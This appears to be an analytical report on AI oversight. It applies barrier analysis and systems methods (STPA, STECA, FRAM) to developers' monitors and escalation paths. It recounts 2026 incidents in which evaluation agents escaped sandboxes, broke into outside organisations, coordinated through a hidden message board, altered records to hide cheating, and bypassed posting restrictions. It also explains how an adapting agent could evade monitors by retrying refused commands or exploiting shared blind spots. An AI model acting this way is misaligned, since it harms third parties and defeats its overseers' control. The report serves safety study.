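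Repeated attempts also weaken the barrier. If the agent rewrites a refused command and tries again, and each version has an independent 10% chance of escaping the monitor, at least one of ten versions gets through with a probability of:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The company can reduce this danger by ending the session after the first refusal, so that the agent cannot keep trying new versions until one works.

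A second monitor gives less protection against an agent that adapts than the monitors' measured overlap suggests. If both monitors miss the same 3.5% of ordinary deletion commands, the agent can get past both by using commands like these. Once it favours them, the joint miss rate can rise towards 100%, so the company cannot rely on a beta factor measured on accidental errors.

Tests in which a model tries to evade the monitors give a better estimate of this risk, although another model may find a method that the first did not. The company should keep this estimate separate from the figure for ordinary errors, which applies only to those errors. An account without permission to delete live data is a stronger protection against an agent that adapts, because it blocks the deletion however the agent writes the command.

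## Do AI developers' monitors and escalation paths pass the tests?

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had automated monitors for the coding agents their own employees used. Neither company monitored all of its evaluations (tests of what a model can do) as closely. In several evaluations that year, agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. These break-ins are probably the best public evidence of how developers' monitors and escalation paths perform, although most of that evidence comes from the developers themselves.

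### Monitors for internal coding agents

OpenAI described its after-the-fact monitor in a March 2026 post. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, the monitor covers about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and reviews sessions about 30 minutes afterward.

OpenAI grades the alerts by severity. Over five months it counted about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, and none at the highest level. Reviewers can read seven alerts a day properly, unlike the 1,009 a day at the database company. But the count would also be low if the monitor missed most misconduct, so it isn't evidence of high recall.

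Anthropic uses a pipeline with several layers. In the generic version that Carlucci and colleagues describe, automated monitors flag sessions, filters discard some flags, software summarises the rest, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. According to Help Net Security, people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. With so few to read, reviewer fatigue is less of a worry than the filters discarding real cases.

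Both systems review sessions only after they end, so an engineer can merge the code before the risk score arrives. As in the release example, that may be soon enough to deal with harmful code, but it is too late to protect an outside organisation that an agent attacks during a session.

Anthropic also has measures that can stop an action before it takes effect, which makes them better candidates for barriers than the pipeline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and the Claude Code classifier for its most autonomous internal agents. An automated review also checks changes to infrastructure code before they merge.

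A fast classifier still provides no protection while it is off. In August, Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months and affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks, according to ai.rud.is.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions to their tasks in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its technical report attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company had not intended to release.

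The first signs had appeared weeks earlier.

| Date | Sign | Who received it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages through a shared software service and reach the internet | An internal team | The activity continues |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about network scanning | On-call response staff | They trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
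| 5 July | The shared service has failed, and monitoring raises an alert | Incident responders | They take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | The public | OpenAI asks the next day whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI's responders | They investigate and link it to ExploitGym |
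| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | OpenAI's responders | They contact Hugging Face and stop the evaluation |

The alert on 27 June was correct and came two weeks before the break-in. Responders even discovered that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. Detection worked, but the responders then made the wrong decision. An evaluation of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they may have considered the alert explained once they correctly traced it to the evaluation, even though the activity was still dangerous.

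The information also did not reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the agents' messages and internet access in May, and the on-call staff had found the message board in June. But in early July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises these missed chances. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

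On 5 July, responders did close the route that the agents had used and report the flaw to the software's maker. But OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The responders had blocked one way out of the sandbox, while the same kind of agent still faced the same kind of task, and some of those tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

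The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI's staff called Hugging Face on 20 July about the credentials they had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realised from this call that both companies were investigating the same incident. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise this.

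Stopping the agents also took more than one decision. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day in its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model and related models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model itself. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed earlier.

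The incident also raises doubts about whether the monitoring was independent of the agents. They could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The access-security test is about who could alter a barrier, so it matters that the agents could read credentials for a tool that was supposed to detect them, even though this doesn't show that any agent switched off a sensor.

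OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from the software that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors and graders read. Keeping those logs out of the agents' reach preserved the monitors' independence in these cases.

### Break-ins that Anthropic found months later

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 of them and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The company therefore took about seven months to notice the earliest break-in.

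All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic's alignment assessment covers seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

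Runs this long could have given a monitor time to raise an alert and a person time to respond. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards, when even a perfect review would have been too late to prevent the harm.

In one incident, an internal research model stopped its own attack once it recognised that it had reached real systems. When Anthropic later reran the model from different points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic therefore thinks the original outcome may have been luck, and the model's restraint should not count as a barrier.

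In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. An escalation path usually starts with a monitor, but an agent that recognises a problem should also have a way to stop and call a person. This would have taken little effort to provide, though it would be a safeguard rather than a barrier, because it works only if the agent uses it.

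In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair for the monitoring Anthropic had at the time, because the search for such incidents began only after another developer's agents had caused a similar one.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. People would have needed about 767,000 hours to check these at 5 minutes each, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but a reviewer from the same model family as the agents may share their blind spots.

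Other cases came to light in the same period. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. The company learned of this in August, and it became public on 10 September. OpenAI halted a separate training run on 20 September.

### Noticing sooner, but not soon enough

One OpenAI model could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI caught some problems with it earlier when only a few people were using it and staff were watching it closely. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then also posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

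OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but competitors in a public programming contest had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Withdrawing the post was therefore only a partial mitigation. Preventing the post would have required raising an alert and stopping the model during the hour it spent looking for a way out.

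The same model exposed a weakness in monitors that check one action at a time. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something OpenAI would never have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model while it developed new tests, trained the model further and built a different monitor.

This monitor checks the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. After-the-fact review can't interrupt the work in this way. The user's decision is a weaker safeguard than the pause, because the user is waiting for the result and may share whatever misunderstanding led the model astray.

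### New monitors for training and evaluations

The Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's 99.9% coverage figure, which was a share of coding traffic, meant little outside coding. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding good results. It had not monitored every training run or evaluation in which a model could use tools. Even perfect coverage of coding traffic would have left ExploitGym unmonitored.

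OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the replacement. It works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity with every token, or piece of text, that it generates.
2. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the actions and the order of events.
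3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system identifies concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

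The fifth step is the most important change. In June, staff could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they need conclusive evidence that the alert is false to let it continue. This is close to the "hold first, then judge" approach, except that the agent keeps working during the 30 minutes in which people decide.

The rule may still not have been enough in June. The staff had found a real explanation for the alert, and someone in a hurry could mistake it for proof of a false alarm. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that require escalation should help, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board would then count as a reason to escalate, whatever evaluation the agents were taking.

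In August, OpenAI was still building parts of its escalation path, including a tool to halt evaluations across the company and a mechanism to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page. Without that mechanism, the agent keeps running when a page goes unanswered, whereas a hold would keep it stopped. The company was also working out who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. Paging three teams is safe only if each team knows it may act without waiting for the other two.

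Anthropic chose a more automatic response for its evaluations. A new classifier checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent therefore can't keep trying new versions of a blocked command, and the person doesn't have to respond within minutes. A false alarm usually interrupts only one test, so a prescribed stop is easy to justify.

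Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning and modified it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. The company had paused riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Before every evaluation, they would check the sandbox, tell the model which systems it may touch, and confirm that the task can be solved. During the run, they would continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the run if it went beyond its scope. Anthropic says that before July these evaluations relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. The partner's configuration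 error was therefore enough to let the agents out.

Even with a better monitor, people can make bad decisions about its alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alerts about flawed training environments as false positives, so models trained in those environments for longer than they should have. OpenAI's on-call staff had also received the right warning in June. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert.

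### From pausing a run to making a case for it

OpenAI also changed what it requires before training starts or resumes. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and collected more evidence about the models' behaviour.

This resembles the reasoning behind a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Without one, staff who want to stop a run may have to show that it is dangerous, as seems to have happened with the June alert.

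Anthropic's risk reporting has a similar structure. In one report, Anthropic argues from numbered claims about a model, such as that it cannot undermine the assessment of its own alignment, and covers monitoring in a section on safeguards. If a safety case for a training run relied on a monitor, it would have to show that the monitor detects the relevant misconduct, that someone will decide to stop the run, and that the stop takes effect in time. A coverage figure is evidence for only a small part of the first point.

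The case would also have to cover when its evidence stops being valid. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased during training runs that contributed to the research model behind the attack. Evidence from the start of such a run would not have applied to the model it produced. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds during training at which staff must contain a problem, fix it during the run or fix it before the next one.

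### Would the new monitors have stopped the agents?

Both developers have used past incidents to test their new monitors. OpenAI concludes that its current system would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, the company would have needed one hour of the more than 24 available. That is well under the limit Bridges recommends for operators, which is half the available time.

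The margin depends on detecting the early signs. During the break-in, agents shared the stolen credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data. A response that took an hour would have been too late to prevent this sharing. The hour starts only when the monitor identifies the activity, so any delay in detection adds to the total response time.

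OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out. If OpenAI based the rating on the outcome, it understated the danger, because a similar command could succeed next time.

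Anthropic compared several monitors on its incidents. Its new live classifiers caught the behaviour reliably, although the company gives no detection rate. The cyber classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three main incidents, and the Claude Code classifier would have blocked two.

New monitors that read transcripts afterwards caught every incident except the worst, Mythos 5's upload of the malicious package. They missed it because they relied on the model's reasoning, which wrongly described the environment as a simulation. The same false belief therefore caused both the agent and its monitor to fail. The database company's monitor could fail in the same way if its agent wrongly reported that it was working on the test copy.

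In Anthropic's experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that a system was real when they saw the results of individual actions without the earlier context. A second monitor could therefore help by reading only what came back from the network, not the agent's explanation. It would miss misconduct that only the chain of thought reveals, so it should supplement the first monitor.

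These tests have the advantage of using real misconduct instead of planted imitations. But the developers already knew what had gone wrong and could adjust their monitors to the same cases they tested them on. OpenAI also notes that a model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a reconstruction. Good results therefore show that a monitor can recognise known incidents, but not how well it will recognise new ones.

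Safeguards that would not qualify as barriers can also make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran agents with the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, and their tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its usual level. If the result holds up, the monitor would face about a hundredth as many demands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models in the attack were running with reduced safeguards.

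### How the systems score

The table applies the tests to one threat, an agent that breaks into an outside organisation's systems during a session. A system passes on detection if it flagged such a case early enough for a response to help, or if the developer's replay showed that it would have. It passes on decision if someone or something made the right choice, and on action if they were able to stop the agent. It passes on testing only if there are published results for the whole route, from a planted or replayed case to a stopped agent.

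OpenAI's earlier alerts pass the detection test because of what happened on 27 June, and the action test because responders were able to stop the evaluation once they decided to. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring fails the independence test because it relied on Mythos 5's account of its surroundings.

No system passes on ownership or testing. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published frameworks don't name anyone with the authority to pause a model, and naming the teams that receive a page does not establish who maintains the monitor. The replays tested whether a monitor would raise an alert, but neither company has published a drill that timed people from the alert to the stop. Anthropic's live classifier is the closest to a barrier, mainly because it doesn't need anyone to respond quickly.

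| System | Detection | Decision | Action | Timing | Independence | Ownership | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: review of internal coding sessions | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Fail | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic: after-the-fact monitoring of internal agents | Fail | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Fail | Fail | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
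| OpenAI: alerts on evaluations before 20 July | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic: sampled review of evaluations before August | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI: whole-session monitor for long-running models | Pass | Undisclosed | Pass | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI: August monitor for training and evaluations | Pass | Undisclosed | Pass | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
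| Anthropic: live classifier for evaluations | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

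## Is barrier analysis a suitable method for AI oversight?

A barrier analysis can only test measures against a threat that somebody has already identified. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the break-ins of 2026 provided such a threat. Critics of the method doubt that analysts can identify the right threats to a complex system in advance. They also doubt that accidents in such systems progress linearly from a threat to a top event.

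### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised barrier models for many years. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that most safety tools, including bow-ties, are 50 to 70 years old and treat an accident as a chain of failures. If accidents are chains, it makes sense to put barriers between the links. She accepts that failing components still cause accidents, but thinks that software has made other causes more common. Software causes accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation they did not foresee, rather than by wearing out.

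Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, producing gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas. This was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

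The protection system and the relief valves all worked as designed. A bow-tie diagram might have shown closing the outlet as a reliable barrier against liquid in the flare and, on another line, releasing gas through the flare as a reliable barrier against high pressure. An analyst who checked one line at a time could have approved both without noticing that the first barrier disables the second.

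The database company could have a similar accident. Suppose the monitor flags a nightly job that deletes old log files, and the hold keeps the command from running. Nobody answers the alert, so the system refuses the command after two hours. After a week of this, the server runs out of storage and the live database stops accepting new records, even though the monitor, the hold and the automatic refusal all worked as designed.

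The Moerdijk accident also shows a limit of the effectiveness test. Tests had once shown that the catalyst was safe, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Everyone thought a runaway reaction was impossible, so nobody had reason to ask whether the relief devices could cope with one.

Hollnagel (2008) takes a milder position in *Risk plus barriers = safety?*, where he argues that barriers are necessary but are a reactive approach, which cannot guarantee safety by itself. A company could agree and still use bow-tie diagrams, as long as it also looked for problems in other ways.

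The evidence that other methods find more is limited. Leveson describes a study of a fertiliser plant in which one expert team used HAZOP, a standard method that examines how operating conditions could deviate from the design. Another team used Leveson's own method, STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis). Neither team knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but overlooked the lack of a requirement to shut off a gas supply, an omission that had contributed to the fire. Both methods produced useful results, but the researchers concluded that HAZOP had left important gaps.

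This was one plant, and Leveson herself says that very few scientific comparisons exist. HAZOP also differs from bow-tie analysis, but according to McLeod and Randle, analysts often take the risks in their bow-ties from HAZOP studies, so the bow-tie is likely to omit anything the HAZOP team missed.

### Harm without a clear top event

Researchers use "loss of control" over AI to mean several quite different processes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects the main distinctions. Loss of control can be sudden or accumulate over years. It can be active, when an AI system undermines human control, or passive, when people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

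A bow-tie diagram centers on a single event, so it fits a sudden, active loss of control fairly well but not a gradual, passive one. If the database company's reviewers read alerts a little less carefully each month, nobody can identify the day on which the company lost control of its agents.

The company could choose a top event anyway, such as reviewers releasing more than 20% of planted deletions, then list what might cause it and look for barriers. This would at least give somebody a reason to act before a real deletion gets through. However, the threshold is arbitrary. If the share of planted deletions released rose from 5% to 19%, the top event would not have occurred, although the danger would have almost quadrupled.

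The diagram also stays the same when the agent adapts to its monitor, for example by putting its deletions in scripts, so someone has to notice the new behavior and add it as a threat.

### The reply from human-factors specialists

McLeod and Randle reject the claim that a bow-tie assumes a linear chain of events. In their view, it assumes only that some controls can block the path from a threat to the top event, whatever the mechanism. They concede that many people who use bow-ties do think of accidents as chains.

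A team could base its bow-tie on a systems analysis. One option is STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, which treats safety as a control problem. Another is FRAM (the functional resonance analysis method), which Hollnagel developed to study how normal variations in linked activities can combine to cause harm. If a FRAM study found that activities in a financial system were amplifying one another's variations, the bow-tie team would look for controls that could detect and dampen the build-up, and examine how those controls might fail.

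The reply is sound in principle, but it doesn't show that people use bow-ties this way. CIEHF defends bow-ties, but it also confirms much of what critics say about their use. Its own members complained that the method can focus attention on specific threats and away from a richer understanding of how threats develop. They also found that barrier models rarely take a systems view of how an organisation affects its front-line workers.

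The two sides are closer than they first appear. Leveson writes that her approach extends the old assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them. Yang and Haugen (2014), in *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk*, argue that other accident theories, including STAMP, can supplement and improve the barrier view. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) tries to change the diagram itself. It describes ordinary bow-ties as a simpler form of loop-free diagram and sets out to build on them.

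### Why one team set bow-ties aside

Carlucci and colleagues considered using bow-ties to analyze a coding agent inside an AI company, but decided against them for two reasons. They argue that a bow-tie traces harm to the failure of individual parts, so it misses hazards that arise when working parts interact. They also argue that it needs a clearly identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

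McLeod and Randle answer the first reason better than the second. An analyst can write "the hold blocks storage clean-up" as a threat even though no part has failed. But somebody still has to choose an event for the middle of the diagram.

Carlucci and colleagues also decided against estimating probabilities. They found no established way to break loss of control into steps that an analyst could quantify. No catastrophic case has occurred, so there is no historical rate, and they consider tests of a model's tendency to misbehave too immature to provide the probabilities.

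They chose three methods designed for systems in which safety depends on how the parts interact: STECA, STPA and FRAM.

### STECA: who is in charge of each control?

Analysts use STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis) to examine a description of how an organisation intends to run a system. They check whether each control has someone in charge and a way to learn whether the control is working, and whether the people in charge coordinate with one another.

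AI developers don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer, based on companies' safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and current laws. Where these sources did not cover a point of governance, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. The description was incomplete or inconsistent on about 50 points.

The sources were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls. There, the main doubts were about whether the controls were adequate, for example whether a 30-minute delay is short enough. The gaps in governance were more basic. The sources named nobody to carry out four important tasks:

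- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and writing the summaries that SB 53 requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or sending its work elsewhere
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

They also did not name anyone who writes the policies that the technical controls enforce. This matters because a sandbox can work perfectly while its rules become looser every month. Reviewers check individual code changes, so they may not notice how much protection the company has lost overall.

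These gaps are in public documents, and the companies may well have people in charge but not name them. The gaps are harder to excuse for the risk assessments and summaries, because the law requires them and outsiders should be able to verify compliance.

In the controls that Carlucci and colleagues describe, an executive responsible for safety may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but no one has the authority to pause or restrict a model already in use if confidence in it falls. They report more broadly that no counterpart has the authority to reduce a model's deployment, which is slightly overstated because their own list of controls also lets the executive "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. OpenAI was still working out who could pause an activity in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging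 Face.

### STPA: when does a correct order cause harm or fail to prevent it?

STPA starts with the losses that an organisation wants to avoid, then maps who gives instructions to whom. In the coding-agent analysis, a safety and security team oversees the software engineers and the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller:

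- does not give it
- gives it
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long

One result was that the safety team might shut down the agent only after it had produced something harmful. A barrier analysis would find the same problem through the timing condition, if someone had drawn the relevant threat.

Other scenarios would be harder to find by looking for broken parts. Staff may assume that another team is dealing with a problem, or they may know that they should stop the agent but expect to suffer personally for doing so. An unnecessary shutdown can also damage trust between teams, making people less likely to order or accept the next shutdown. This gives the database company a reason to reduce false alerts beyond easing the reviewers' workload.

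### FRAM: how do working controls become weaker?

Analysts use FRAM to examine how harm could emerge even if every control works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues modelled four activities: developing software with the agent, generating and running code, adding the code to the shared codebase, and monitoring the agent. They treated two others, providing the infrastructure and setting policies, as background.

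They describe four patterns in which ordinary changes can gradually or suddenly weaken oversight.

| Pattern | How protection weakens |
| --- | --- |
| Correlated control drift | Exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows |
| Model swap discontinuity | A new model changes the agent's behaviour overnight, but the monitor is still calibrated to the old one |
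| Codebase saturation | The agent's code, tests and documentation become the standard by which people and software judge its later work |
| Rationale-anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and checks whether the two match, instead of judging the code independently |

Drift is dangerous because the same pressures affect every control. Staff want to work faster, are tired of false alerts and have come to trust the agent, so they loosen permissions, monitoring and review at about the same time. Each change may be reasonable, but a company that counts these controls as independent barriers will overestimate its protection.

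Codebase saturation is a loop in which the agent writes code, the company adopts it, and the agent reads it before writing more. Any bad habit the agent has can spread to the tests that should catch it. An ordinary bow-tie diagram has no loops, so it could show the weakened tests but not the process that keeps weakening them.

The researchers derived these patterns from how the activities depend on one another and did not observe them in a company, but developers' reports from 2026 contain similar cases. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, and this kind of change makes swapping models risky. Some of Anthropic's new monitors missed Mythos 5's malicious upload because they accepted the model's mistaken explanation. Carlucci and colleagues expect a similar error from human reviewers.

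### What the three analyses leave out

FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe how companies intend the work to happen. Analysts using FRAM also normally assume that technology's performance varies little, and Carlucci and colleagues had to set that assumption aside for an AI agent.

A more serious limitation of FRAM for AI oversight is that it assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitor. Replacing bow-ties with FRAM therefore does not resolve the objection that AI systems may adapt. STPA is more promising because, according to Leveson, it can identify intentional as well as accidental causes. In one of the STPA scenarios for the coding agent, the agent detects that a shutdown is coming and acts before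 the shutdown is complete.

All three methods depend on judgement, and other analysts could have identified different hazards. The researchers' use of language models may also have affected which scenarios and patterns they considered. They discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the controls they had assumed. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, and their results are best treated as a list of possible problems for a developer to check.

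Barrett and colleagues, who also apply STPA to AI, limit their scope in a similar way. They focus on a simple system with one controller and do not fully address several agents working together or AI systems that improve themselves.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators consider requiring regular operational figures as well as written frameworks, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Detailed figures could go to an auditor in confidence, because they might help an attacker. The operational figures would be just as useful for checking whether a barrier still provides the risk reduction credited to it.

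### Bow-ties drawn for AI

Some researchers already use bow-ties for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats both bow-ties and STPA as tools that analysts can adapt to advanced AI. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used bow-ties in interviews with people who develop AI agents. Participants placed a risk in the middle of the diagram and listed its causes, its consequences and the controls they had applied. The interviewers accepted any control, technical or not, that could prevent a cause from leading to the risk, which is reasonable in an interview but too lenient for identifying barriers.

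A preprint posted in June 2026, before any peer review, goes much further and estimates a 12.8% chance of losing human control over advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. Its bow-tie diagram has six threats, six consequences and 30 entries for barriers, some of which appear on several lines.

Three of its prevention barriers show what happens when we apply the detect-decide-act rule.

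| Listed barrier | Threat | Detects | Decides | Acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Interpretability and Monitoring | An AI system pretends to share its developers' goals | Yes | No | No |
| International Governance AI Frameworks | An AI system seeks power and resources | No | In part | No |
| Redundant Kill Switches | An AI system disables the means of shutting it down | No | No | Yes |

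Interpretability, a governance framework and a kill switch are not barriers as the preprint lists them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may reveal deception, but somebody still has to respond. A governance framework can set out who makes decisions, but it cannot detect or stop an AI system. A kill switch can stop one, if someone knows when to use it. Its independence is also doubtful, because the preprint lists it against the threat of an AI system that disables kill switches. Monitoring, a kill switch and someone authorised to decide could together form a barrier, but the preprint lists monitoring and the kill switch on different lines.

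Sandboxing, another of its entries, does better, because it can work as a passive barrier.

The preprint's estimates are even less convincing. It gives monitoring a 50% chance of failure, which would only halve the risk, and by its own account has no direct quotation to support the range around this figure. None of the 30 entries has a central estimate below 40%, so none comes close to reducing the risk tenfold. The calculation also treats all barriers as independent.

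The interval is also misleadingly narrow. The simulation draws each uncertain input separately, so high and low values largely cancel out. But the experts behind the inputs could all be too optimistic or all be too pessimistic. The preprint's formula gives about 4% with every input at the low end of its range and about 30% with every input at the high end.

The preprint also misinterprets its severity score. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and takes this as a sign that mitigation would be effective in most scenarios. However, its formula already multiplies the score by the roughly 13% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences. The result therefore provides no reassurance about what would happen after a loss of control.

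Most of these problems come from the entries and the estimates, so a different diagram would not have solved them. The barrier tests were useful because they exposed entries that could not stop anything, but they could not have revealed which threats were missing.

### Using the methods together

Systems analysis and barrier analysis answer different questions, so a company does not have to choose between them.

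| Method | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| STECA | Who is in charge of each control, and how do they know whether it works? |
| STPA | Which instructions could cause harm if they are missing, wrong or badly timed? |
| FRAM | How could ordinary changes weaken several controls together? |
| Barrier analysis | Can this measure stop this particular threat by itself? |
| LOPA | How much do the barriers reduce the risk? |

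Suppose the database company lets managers exempt a job from the monitor if it causes many false alerts. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA and FRAM. STECA would show that the company's rules name the people who can stop and restart an agent, but nobody who can cancel an exemption. With STPA, the company would find that an exemption could be dangerous if a manager gives it to a job that can delete customer records, or leaves it in place after somebody has changed what the job does.

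A FRAM analysis would examine changes over time. If managers exempt five jobs a month, there are 60 exemptions after a year. Suppose false alerts have fallen from 1,000 a day to 400, and two of the ten daily deletion commands now come from exempt jobs. The monitor checks only the other eight and flags 7.2 of them on average. Precision has doubled from about 0.9% to 1.8%, so a manager who watched only the alerts would think the monitor had improved, even though missed deletions have risen from 1 a day to 2.8.

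The company can now add "an exempt job issues a deletion command" to its bow-tie diagram as a threat. This threat's line has no barrier, because the monitor does not check commands from exempt jobs, so they can never trigger the hold.

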